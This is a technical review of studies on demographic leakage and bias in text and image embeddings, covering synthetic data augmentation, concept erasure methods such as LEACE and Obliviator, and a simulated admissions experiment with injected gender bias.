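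They tested the method on five questions with about 200,000 answers each, roughly 30,000 of them by learners. To imitate a question with little data, they kept only 1% of the training answers, about 1,400 per question. Their counts imply that only 5 to 26 of these were high-scoring answers by learners. The test sets stayed at full size, about 30,000 answers each. They fine-tuned BERT ten times for each condition.

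Each method added 20 high-scoring learner answers. Besides BRIDGE, Wang and colleagues tried adding real answers from the unused 99%, copies of the few such answers already in the training set, and GPT-4o paraphrases of those few. The table gives bias amplification $A$ in percentage points, averaged over the ten runs.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
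| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Without added examples, the model widened the gap in top scores on all five questions, by 3% to 9% of the original gap. BRIDGE roughly halved this widening on average, while adding copies or paraphrases hardly helped. Overall accuracy barely changed under any method. On question 4, where the gap widened most, neither BRIDGE nor adding real answers reduced the widening.

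BRIDGE also did slightly better than real answers on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that each synthetic answer is a clearer training example because it puts typical high-scoring content into learner phrasing. They did not test this, and for every question the lead was no larger than the standard deviation of BRIDGE's results across the ten runs. It is safer to conclude that 20 synthetic answers worked about as well as 20 real ones, which helped little on two of the five questions.

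Rewriting accounted for most of the improvement on question 5, where it cut the excess in the average score gap from 0.0134 to 0.0012 before any filtering. Filtering mattered more on question 1, where rewriting alone cut the excess from 0.0279 to 0.0154 and filtering then reduced it to 0.0079.

The negative value on question 1 does not show that the model no longer underrates high-scoring learners, as Wang and colleagues conclude, because wrongly raised scores cancel wrongly lowered ones in $A$. In the earlier example, suppose that the retrained model still wrongly lowers 12 learner answers but now wrongly raises 12 others instead of 4. The learners' rate returns to 4.0% and $A$ falls to 0, although the same 12 good answers still lose their top scores. Adding examples could well have this effect. If 8 of 200 learner answers have the top score, adding 20 more top-scoring answers raises the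 share from 4% to 13%, which encourages the model to give higher scores to learner phrasing in general. To rule this out, the study would have to report how many high-scoring learner answers the model wrongly lowered.

The method also depends on the test measuring knowledge rather than language. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that content and phrasing may be impossible to separate when the test also assesses expression, as an English essay would.

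### Essays written for racial and ethnic groups

Educational Testing Service (ETS) has tested whether synthetic essays need to resemble a particular group's writing. Its study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), used 12,875 essays by American pupils from the public PERSUADE 2.0 collection. White pupils wrote 46% of the essays and Asian pupils wrote 4%.

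Badola and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at a time, all with the same score and by pupils of the same racial or ethnic group, without naming the group. The model had to write down its guess of the group, then write new essays in the same style that would earn the same score. After discarding faulty output, they had about 5,000 essays from GPT-4 and 5,500 from GPT-4o.

Both models guessed poorly, naming the right group for about a third of the essays, compared with a fifth expected from random guessing among the five groups. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of the examples.

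The researchers split the essays by whether the guess was right, left out those based on White pupils' work, and added each set separately to the training data for an essay scorer, a fine-tuned small version of the encoder DeBERTa. The table gives the standardized mean difference for each group, where a positive value means the model scored the group's essays higher than the human raters did.

| Essays added | Number | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
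|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4, right guess | 1,249 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, wrong guess | 2,764 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o, right guess | 1,182 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, wrong guess | 3,035 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Every set of added essays brought the model's scores closer to the human raters' scores for every group. Agreement with the raters changed little (quadratic weighted kappa was 0.826 without the added essays and 0.825 to 0.833 with them).

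The added essays probably did not work by teaching the scorer how under-represented groups write. Those with the right guess did not help more than the others, and White pupils gained too, although the researchers added nothing for them. The original model scored everyone too high by a similar amount, and the additions mainly corrected that. The gap between the highest and lowest group values did not shrink. It was 0.03 without additions and 0.03 to 0.07 with them, though the test set had only about 100 essays for each of the two smallest groups, so differences of this size could be chance.

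The effect of the writer's style is harder to judge. A wrong guess did not necessarily produce an essay in the wrong style, because the model had still seen five real essays by pupils of the intended group and could have imitated them. The sets with wrong guesses were also more than twice as large. Badola and colleagues say they do not know which properties of the essays caused the improvement. A useful control would be the same number of synthetic essays based on White pupils' work. Part of the correction may also be luck, since the researchers chose the best version of each scorer using the same 2,000 essays they used to report the results.

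*Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026), a related ETS study, supports the view that the added examples need not target a group. The researchers had the same two language models write essays at every score level without mentioning race, and fine-tuned a separate DeBERTa scorer for each of seven essay topics. Scorers trained only on pupils' essays tended to give Asian and Pacific Islander pupils higher scores than the raters did. Adding synthetic essays reduced this difference on all seven topics, including from more than 0.2 to about 0.1 on the topic of driverless cars. Each topic's test set had only 15 to 43 essays by these pupils.

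The synthetic essays differed from real ones in ways that simple counts of errors and vocabulary did not show. Scorers trained on pupils' essays agreed well with the raters on other pupils' essays, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.89. On GPT-4's essays, their agreement with the score GPT-4 had aimed for was only 0.29 to 0.69. A scorer could learn to treat synthetic essays as a separate kind of text, which would limit what it learns from them about pupils. On one topic, adding GPT-4o's essays lowered agreement on pupils' essays from 0.77 to 0.61.

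North and Ormerod (2025), in *Cyborg Data*, fine-tuned a Llama model on a tenth of 15,594 training essays written by pupils, had it score the rest, and trained smaller scorers on all of them. One small scorer reached a kappa of 0.81, up from 0.66 when trained on the tenth alone. For another, the standardized mean difference was 0.002 when the language model had scored 10% of the training essays and 0.165 when it had scored 90%. Machine-made scores can pass on the scoring tendencies of the model that produced them, even when the essays are real.

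Badola and colleagues came closest to testing for leakage. They trained a separate DeBERTa classifier to predict race from the essays, and it was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "White". This suggests the essays carry a weak signal of race, but the classifier did not use the scorer's embeddings. They also did not repeat the test after adding essays. Zhang and colleagues did not measure leakage.

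### Rewritten sentences about cash

In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri, Mallireddy and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences about men as sentences about women. GPT-4 could adjust the rest of the sentence as well as the gendered words, turning "He mans the grill" into "She tends the grill", where swapping words from a list would give "She mans the grill". Automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the label or were toxic, and people reviewed a sample.

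The models had to predict whether a short sentence mentions cash. A model trained on the original data was right for 98.6% of the sentences about men and 91.3% of those about women, a gap of 7.2 points. Adding sentences made by simple word swaps cut the gap to 0.7 points but lowered overall accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. Adding sentences rewritten by GPT-4 cut the gap to 1.9 points, with higher accuracy for sentences about women, and raised overall accuracy to 99.1%.

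This is weak evidence for harder tasks, since searching for the word "cash" would work nearly as well. It is not direct evidence about leakage, because the classifier used weighted word counts and the experiment involved no encoder, frozen or fine-tuned.

### Why a smaller gap does not show less leakage

When the encoder is frozen, adding examples can narrow a score gap, but the embeddings still contain the same information about the writer. The ETS and California scorers were fine-tuned, so their embeddings did change. However, they were trained only to match the target scores, with no direct penalty for encoding information about the writer.

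A fine-tuned scorer can even close a gap by using the group information in the embedding. Suppose an encoder represents each answer with two numbers. The first measures content but is 0.2 too low for learners because it responds to their simpler wording. The second is 1 for learner phrasing and 0 otherwise. A scorer that uses only the first number underrates learners by 0.2. After training on more high-scoring learner answers, it could add 0.2 times the second number to close the gap. The embedding would still identify every learner, and erasing the second number would bring the gap back. In Shen and colleagues' study, the networks that received each person's group as an input became fairer in a similar way.

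Before adding any examples, Wang and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use BERT embeddings to tell learners from other pupils with the same score, with an AUC of 0.794 to 0.830. They take this to mean that the groups differ only in style, although answers with the same score on a three-score scale could also differ in quality. They did not repeat the measurement on the scorers trained with BRIDGE, using a new probe and the same real answers, which would have tested whether the added examples reduced the leakage.

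## Experiments that erase the signal from finished embeddings

Developers who want to hide an attribute can alter the embeddings without changing the training texts or the encoder, as Fan and colleagues did to remove information about source and language. Erasure therefore also works on embeddings from a company that keeps its encoder private.

The main requirement for erasure is attribute labels, which an organisation may not have or may not be allowed to collect. LEACE needs them only for fitting, but residualization needs them for every text it processes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) proposes using written profiles of people, instead of labels, to work out what to erase. Augmentation can need labels too, as Sha and colleagues' method of choosing forum posts did.

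An eraser also needs testing on people whose texts were not used to fit it. As He et al. point out, a fully trained linear probe must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, so that figure is not evidence that the eraser works on new writers. A useful test trains new probes, including a nonlinear one, on the erased embeddings of some new writers and scores them on other new writers.

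### Erasers for nonlinear signals

LEACE equalises only the groups' averages, so it would change nothing in the earlier example where the A essays have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the B essays have (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Newer erasers compare the groups' whole distributions. One measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

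where $a$ and $a'$ are random embeddings from group A, $b$ and $b'$ are random embeddings from group B, and $\sigma$ is a constant. The function $k$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. In the example, with $\sigma^2 = 2$, two random draws from the same group have an average $k$ of 0.568, and two essays from different groups always have a $k$ of 0.368. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 0.736 = 0.400.

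Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use this measure in an eraser called LEOPARD. It deletes directions to make the discrepancy between groups as small as possible in the directions that remain. Deleting the second number in the example leaves both groups with the values 1 and −1, so the discrepancy is 0 and no probe can tell the languages apart. The deletion also destroys anything else the second number recorded. The user decides how many directions to keep, and Saillenfest and Lemberger say no single choice suits every purpose. They tested LEOPARD on embeddings of biographies and tweets, and report that it hid gender and race from nonlinear probes better than earlier methods on many tests. Neural networks trained on the erased embeddings were also fairer, but moderately less accurate.

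Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues designed, trains a series of small networks, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Each network minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,S) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,X^i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,Y) ,$$

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that can detect nonlinear patterns. $Z$ is the new embedding, $S$ the attribute, $X$ the original embedding, $X^i$ the network's input and $Y$ the task label, if the developer has one. The weights $\tau$ set how strongly the network tries to keep useful information while it removes the attribute. Working in small steps lets the researchers track how much accuracy each further reduction in leakage costs. Across several language models, the cost was lower for the more capable ones, which Akbari and colleagues attribute to a clearer separation between the attribute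 and other information in their embeddings.

They also explain why some earlier nonlinear erasers fail. Those methods convert each embedding into a longer list of nonlinear features and erase the attribute linearly from that list. This protects against a linear probe that uses the same features, but a probe that combines them differently can still find the attribute.

### Race in embeddings of clinical notes

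In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) considered a hospital that might restrict access to patients' notes but store embeddings of them for search or monitoring. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to write the summary of a patient's stay from the rest of the discharge note. They then trained probes on 20,000 notes to predict the patient's recorded race from the model's internal vectors. They tested the probes on 2,500 notes from other patients, with equal numbers from five racial groups, so guessing would score 20%.

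For each note, they probed both the vector of the last token before the model starts writing and the average over all tokens, which is how many text encoders do their pooling. To hide race in the last token's vector, the researchers used adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the model and so is not erasure of finished embeddings. They kept only versions of the model for which a linear probe for race scored within 2.5 points of 20% on a separate set of validation patients. From those they chose the version with the best summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with the wording of the clinician's summary from 0 to 100.

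| Training | Linear probe, last token | Neural network probe, last token | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 23.0% | 21.9% | 14.90 |
| Weak adversary, chosen version | 20.3% | 20.6% | 14.54 |
| Weak adversary, training continued | 22.7% | 22.8% | 14.34 |
| Strongest adversary | 22.8% | 22.5% | 7.24 |

Race prediction from the chosen version was close to chance, and its summaries were only slightly worse. The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests, because this version scored 22.3% on the validation patients, compared with 22.9% for an early version trained without an adversary. The signal came back when training continued. The strongest adversary halved the quality of the summaries without hiding race any better.

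The average vector leaked much more. A linear probe predicted race from it with about 32% accuracy, even in the version chosen for its low leakage. When the researchers applied the adversary to the average vector instead, the best result was 30.8%, far outside the budget. Gender was even easier to predict, with 99.5% accuracy from the average vector after adversarial training (guessing would score 50%). Cues to race are probably spread across the whole note, so an average over all its tokens includes them.

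Liu and colleagues also tried four ways of deleting directions from the finished last-token vectors and concluded that this kind of removal is not enough. Their experiment can't settle the question because there was too little signal to erase. The unaltered vectors scored 21.4% and the treated ones 20.5% to 21.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Liu and colleagues did not try the same methods on the average vector, where the effect would have been easier to measure.

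Race could still be inferred from the summaries. A classifier trained on the chosen model's summaries was right 29.9% of the time, and one trained on the clinicians' own was right 29.8% of the time. Only 0.56% of the generated summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so the clues must mostly have been indirect, such as illnesses, medication and social history. An unmodified model instructed to stay neutral still used words such as "race" or "ethnicity" in 46% of its summaries. With the strongest adversary, accuracy fell to 20.4%, but the summaries then shared almost no medical terms with the clinicians' versions. A hospital that hides race in its stored vectors therefore gains little if the same people can also read the summaries.

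### Age, race and sex in chest X-rays

Two 2026 studies of chest X-rays give more detailed evidence on erasure. Their encoders embed images instead of text, but the erasers and probes work the same way. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from embeddings of X-rays from 15,000 patients. The table gives the AUC of new probes for two encoders: BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and captions, and RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays.

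| Encoder | Attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | Neural network, before | Neural network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| | Race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| | Sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| | Race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| | Sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

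LEACE hid most of the signal from linear probes but hardly affected a neural network's ability to predict sex from RAD-DINO embeddings. The 0.442 for age is below chance, probably because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE to every patient, including those in the probe's test set. If the groups' averages match over all patients, any small difference between the groups in the training set comes with the opposite difference in the test set, so the probe learns the wrong direction. They deliberately included every patient to study the effect of erasure, but erasure could work less well on new patients.

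Erasure nevertheless made diagnoses fairer for some age groups. Askari and Golnari measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often a model calls a patient with a disease healthy. With BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points above that of the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points above it afterwards. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The AUC for diagnosis fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. But with BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. Sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the embeddings, yet the sex gap in underdiagnosis was close to zero before and after erasure.

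The study also tested whether an attacker can tell from a model's outputs that a particular patient was in its training data, which the field often calls leakage too. Erasure made no difference to this risk. For a neural network on RAD-DINO embeddings, the attacker's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. Using a linear model on the same embeddings lowered it to 0.694 and slightly improved diagnosis. Patients whose demographics were easy to infer were no more exposed to this attack than others. Across 72 comparisons, the correlation between the two risks stayed between −0.035 and 0.035 after accounting for factors such as the number of X-rays per patient.

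### Fifty-one attempts to hide a patient's sex

Parikh and colleagues tried many ways to hide patients' sex in a model that detects fluid in the lungs. They ran 51 configurations once each, with the strict criterion that no probe should predict sex much better than chance. The table lists the 13 configurations that altered finished embeddings.

| Method | Configurations | AUC for diagnosis | AUC for sex, best probe | Met the criterion |
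|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 |
| LEACE | 2 | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 | 0 |
| LEACE on nonlinear features | 3 | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 | 0 |
| Matching averages and covariances | 2 | 0.832–0.839 | 0.650–0.853 | 0 |
| LEOPARD | 3 | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 | 0 |
| Obliviator | 3 | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 | 3 |

Obliviator hid sex almost completely, but it greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy. The other methods kept most of the diagnostic accuracy, but sex was still easy to predict from the embeddings. Parikh and colleagues cite different papers for LEOPARD and Obliviator from the ones that introduced them, so the versions they tested may not match the originals.

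Of the 51 configurations, 16 met the criterion, but most of those have limited use. One gave every patient the same output. Six released a single risk score instead of an embedding. Three added random noise to each embedding, and sex could be predicted again when the researchers released several noisy copies for the same patient. One met the criterion on the test patients but not on a separate development set. The remaining five, three from Obliviator and two from models trained with a penalty for encoding sex, all lost at least 0.02 of diagnostic AUC.

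These results may be too pessimistic for many texts. A chest X-ray shows the patient's sex directly in the anatomy, whereas Sha and colleagues found that BERT embeddings of students' forum posts predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.591. Removing a weak signal may sacrifice less task accuracy. Biographies and admissions files are more like X-rays, since probes can predict gender from them almost perfectly. On text embeddings, Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator kept more task accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure, though it still lost some as the probes came closer to chance.

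### How removing an attribute can create new bias

Hiding an attribute completely can make decisions worse when the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Suppose again that 70% of A speakers' essays and 40% of B speakers' essays are strong. If the embeddings reveal nothing about first language, a model must classify the same share $r$ of each group's essays as strong. It then makes errors on at least $|0.7-r|$ of the A essays and $|0.4-r|$ of the B essays, and these shares add up to at least 0.3 for any $r$. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates. The same limit applies to images and tables of data.

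Parikh and colleagues measured the effect on five datasets of personal or neighbourhood records and two X-ray tasks. They trained networks to hide group membership, either across all cases or only among cases with the same label. The networks learned new representations instead of erasing the group from finished embeddings, but the goal was the same. To make the groups differ more, they removed half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In the table, the error gap is the difference between the groups' error rates among cases with the same label. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far predicted risks were, on average, from the true outcomes.

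| Prediction | Error gap, unaltered | Hidden overall | Hidden within labels | Calibration gap, unaltered | Hidden overall | Hidden within labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| High-level occupation | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Neighbourhood crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Credit default | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
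| Reoffending | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Hiding the group overall widened the error gap on four of the five datasets of records. On the X-rays it narrowed the error gap but made the predicted risks less accurate, with errors that differed by sex. For fluid in the lungs, the model overestimated women's risk by 6.9 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3.2. Hiding the group only within labels gave smaller error gaps on every dataset except neighbourhood crime, whose test set had just 400 rows. It also kept the predictions nearly as accurate as the unaltered model's, but the calibration gap still grew.

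Parikh and colleagues also tested their proof that the effect of hiding a group overall may not last when the groups' rates of positive labels change. They trained models on records in which both groups had the same rate, then tested them on populations where the rates differed more and more. When the group was hidden overall, the difference in positive decisions between the groups grew from 0.02 to 0.19. When the group was hidden within labels, the error gap stayed small, starting at 0.05 and ending at 0.03.

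### Erasure and augmentation compared

None of the studies discussed here compares a recent eraser with augmentation on the same texts, using the same encoder, probe and downstream task. Tokpo and colleagues come closest. With ALBERT, training on swapped text hid gender stereotypes much better than the older eraser Sent-debias did, but with BERT it was hardly better. They probed the embeddings of single words in sentences, not of whole texts.

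Two studies of biographies allow a rough comparison of how much LEACE and gender balancing improve fairness. Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced by a fifth the gap between men and women in how often a refitted model recognised their profession. Han and colleagues reduced the gap by two fifths by balancing the genders within each profession, but lost some accuracy. The studies used different embeddings and models, so these figures do not show that balancing is generally better.

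The two approaches also protect different people. If a school shares embeddings of pupils' essays with an outside company, training the school's own scoring model on more essays does not stop the company from inferring pupils' first languages. Erasure makes that inference harder. If the school only wants fair scores, better training data may help more, and erasure could remove evidence of proficiency along with first language.

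A direct test would use one frozen encoder and four versions of the scoring system: unaltered, with augmented training data, with erased embeddings, and with both. Researchers would train new linear and nonlinear probes and test how well they predict first language from the same real essays by new writers, both overall and among essays with the same human score. They would also have to refit the scoring model after erasure, since refitting can bring back part of the gap.

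## Simulated admissions decisions with known scores

A model trained on biased scores can use leakage to reproduce the bias. With real data, researchers can seldom measure how much bias it reproduces, because nobody knows what the fair scores would have been. For *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel therefore treated real admissions scores as fair, added an advantage for men, and measured how much of that advantage reappeared in the predictions of models trained on embeddings.

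### The applications and the added bias

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20. The researchers embedded every applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They kept the first 250 numbers of the embedding for each type of document and added some structured data but no demographic information, for a total of about 1,000 numbers per applicant.

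To create biased training scores, they added $b$ points to every man's score, subtracted $b$ points from every woman's, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They repeated the experiment with values of $b$ from 0 to 2.5. The downstream model, a ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), scored only applications it had not trained on.

They measured bias with an audit. They used a language model to help make a male and a female version of each application by swapping the gender cues in the essays, letters and résumés. For example, an Eagle Scout could become a holder of the Girl Scout Gold Award. Replacement names came from past applicants from the same country. The audit bias is the average difference between the predicted scores of the two versions, and it is positive when the male versions score higher on average.

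### How label bias passes into predictions

The researchers proved that a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its embeddings allow has an audit bias of

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b\;\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(X_m)-\pi(X_f)\big] .$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the baseline audit bias of the same kind of model trained on fair scores, $X_m$ and $X_f$ are the male and female versions of an application, and $\pi$ is the probability that the applicant is a man given the embedding.

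The formula holds because such a model learns the expected fair score plus the expected bonus for applicants with a given embedding. If an embedding implies an 80% chance that the applicant is a man, the expected bonus is $0.8b - 0.2b = 0.6b$. Changing the gender cues changes that probability, and the expected bonus moves by $2b$ times the change.

In these data, changing the cues from female to male raised the probability by 0.91 on average, and the baseline was −0.64. With an advantage of 1 point each way, the audit bias is therefore

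$$-0.64 + 2 \times 1 \times 0.91 = 1.18 ,$$

so the male version of an application scores about 1.18 points higher than the female version. The two terms cancel when $b$ is about 0.35. A model trained on scores that favour men by 0.7 points would then pass the audit. The baseline is uncertain, with a reported margin of 0.56, but the audit bias the researchers observed rose with $b$ much as the formula predicts.

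A probe's AUC depends only on whether it ranks men above women, but the amount of bias that passes through depends on how far its predictions move when the cues change. Probes that predicted gender had an AUC of 0.996 on the OpenAI embeddings and 0.982 on those from an open encoder, mxbai-embed-large-v1. With the open encoder, however, changing the cues moved the estimated probability by only 0.67, so an advantage of 1 point each way would add 1.34 points of bias, compared with 1.82 for the OpenAI embeddings.

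The formula assumes the bonus depends only on gender. Real raters may favour men only in borderline cases or only in some subjects, and the bias in a model's predictions could then be larger or smaller.

### How fair scores can produce a biased model

The negative baseline means that a model trained on the officers' actual scores rated female versions higher. The evidence suggests that this was not because the officers favoured women. Among applicants with similar qualifications, men's scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41. Models trained on broader information about the applicants also showed almost no audit bias.

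The researchers proved that a linear model can fail the audit even when its training scores are fair. Its bias is

$$s^\top\, \mathrm{Var}(R)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y) ,$$

where $R$ is the embedding, $Y$ the fair score and $s$ the average change in the embedding when the gender cues change from female to male. The other two factors are the weights of an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $R$.

Suppose that experience in public service is worth 2 points, and that 60% of women and 40% of men have it. The embedding records gender but not public service. Women receive an average of 1.2 points for service and men 0.8, so the model predicts best by giving every woman 0.4 points more. Changing "she" to "he" then lowers an applicant's predicted score by 0.4 points, although the officers looked only at public service. The formula gives the same result. If $R$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and there are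 as many men as women, then $s$ is 1, the variance of $R$ is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.1, which gives −0.4.

The same mechanism may explain why an internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Most accounts blame bias in the company's past hiring, but a model that lacked some job-relevant information correlated with gender could have behaved in the same way. An audit of the outputs cannot distinguish the two causes, though the first calls for better scores and the second for better features.

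### Removing gender from the embeddings

Orthogonalization adjusts the embeddings so that each number in them is uncorrelated with gender, a property closely related to linear guardedness. If it made the embeddings fully independent of gender, men and women would have the same distribution of embeddings, and any admissions rule based only on the embeddings would accept them at the same rate. If 100 men and 100 women competed for 40 places and 26 of the 40 best applicants were women, such a rule would admit about 20 women, so it would reject at least about six of those 26.

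Orthogonalization removed gender only partly, but it pushed decisions towards equal rates. The admitted classes had lower fair scores than those chosen with expert-defined features, and a moderate audit bias remained. A linear model can't learn a gender-only bonus from features that are uncorrelated with gender, so the remaining bias probably had the same source as in the baseline. The researchers warn that American courts might treat the method as illegal balancing by gender or race.

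### Removing gender from the text

Before encoding each application, the researchers redacted it by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", names with placeholders, and titles, family roles and gendered organisations with neutral terms. This makes the male and female versions identical, so the audit bias is zero by construction.

New models could still predict gender from embeddings of the redacted applications, with an AUC of 0.813. Suppose such a model puts the probability of being a man at 0.65 on average for men and 0.35 for women. With $b = 1$, the expected bonus is 0.6 points higher for men than for women. The audit cannot detect this difference, because it changes only the cues that redaction already removed.

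Recruitment data with known fair scores show a similar pattern. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a fair score and a gender-biased score. A classifier using the same OpenAI encoder identified gender for 99.5% of the CVs with original biographies and 80.2% of those with redacted ones. The researchers trained scoring models on the biased scores and counted how many of the 100 test candidates with the highest fair scores appeared in each model's top 100. The published recall rates imply that the 100 candidates with the highest fair scores were 49 men and 51 women.

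| Training | Men found, out of 49 | Women found, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 47 | 24 |
| Original biographies, with an adversary | 47 | 29 |
| Redacted biographies | 42 | 36 |
| Redacted biographies, with an adversary | 41 | 37 |

Redaction helped women more than adversarial training did, but the model still found 86% of the best men and only 71% of the best women.

How much signal survives depends on the documents. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesia training programme. They replaced names with placeholders and gendered words with their female forms, then trained a classifier to predict gender. Averaged across the two genders, it classified 57.3% of letters correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its overall accuracy was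 63.3%, lower than the 69% it would have scored by always answering "male", because 69% of the letters were about men. Masking the most predictive remaining words, such as "humanitarian" for women and "military" for men, lowered the average only to 56%. Admissions files also contain essays, résumés and transcripts, which probably explains their stronger signal.

The remaining cues are also hard to anticipate. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, a probe could still predict gender from machine-written German résumés, but men's and women's résumés did not differ consistently in their use of words from standard lists of assertive and caring terms.

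### Averaging predictions over swapped copies

The researchers also left the training texts alone and changed how the model scored applicants. For a model $h$, the averaged prediction is

$$h_T(x) = w\,h(x_m) + (1-w)\,h(x_f) ,$$

where $x_m$ and $x_f$ are the male and female versions of the application and $w$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Both versions get the same final score, so the audit bias is again zero.

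Averaging generally produced better admitted classes than redaction or orthogonalization. A plausible reason is that names and pronouns were present during training and accounted for most of the injected bonus, so the model relied less on subtler cues. Averaging then cancelled the part of the score that depended on names and pronouns. A model trained on redacted text can learn the bonus only from the subtler cues, which remain when it scores new applicants.

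But averaging also removes the baseline difference, which seems to have been a proxy for real qualifications. In the public service example, the model gives women 0.4 extra points because the embedding doesn't capture their service. Averaging over the two versions removes those points, so women score lower than they deserve. In the experiment, the averaged models admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than models with expert-defined features did.

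### Replacing the embedding with a rubric

Orthogonalization, redaction and averaging all try to remove gender from a rich embedding, whereas rubric embeddings include only information that the officers consider relevant. The researchers listed the information that the officers' scoring guide called for and had GPT-5 mini extract it from each document. When a preliminary model's output differed sharply from the officers' judgments, the researchers looked for relevant information they had missed and added it.

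Of the resulting 396 features, 335 came from transcripts, such as grades in microeconomics and calculus. Another 39 came from recommendation letters, including how strongly the writer endorsed the applicant. Essays supplied 14 and résumés 8. The features still weakly predicted gender, with an AUC of 0.617, probably because men and women differ somewhat in their courses and careers.

The audit bias stayed near zero no matter how large the advantage for men was. The design makes this result more likely, because only 61 of the 396 features could change in the audit. The researchers did not create male and female versions of the transcripts, which contain no names or gender cues. When the language model extracted the 61 features again from the male and female versions of the other materials, most barely changed, though a few shifted detectably.

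### Who was admitted

The researchers then simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, about 222 people. They judged each admitted class by its share of women and its average fair score. They report the comparisons mostly as graphs, so the table describes the results in words.

| Input to the model | AUC for gender | Audit bias | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
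| Unaltered embeddings | 0.996 | Rises steadily with the advantage for men | Almost no women at $b = 2.5$, and the average fair score falls |
| Orthogonalized embeddings | Not reported | Moderate | Lower fair scores than with the rubric |
| Redacted embeddings | 0.813 | Zero by construction | Fewer women and lower fair scores than with the rubric |
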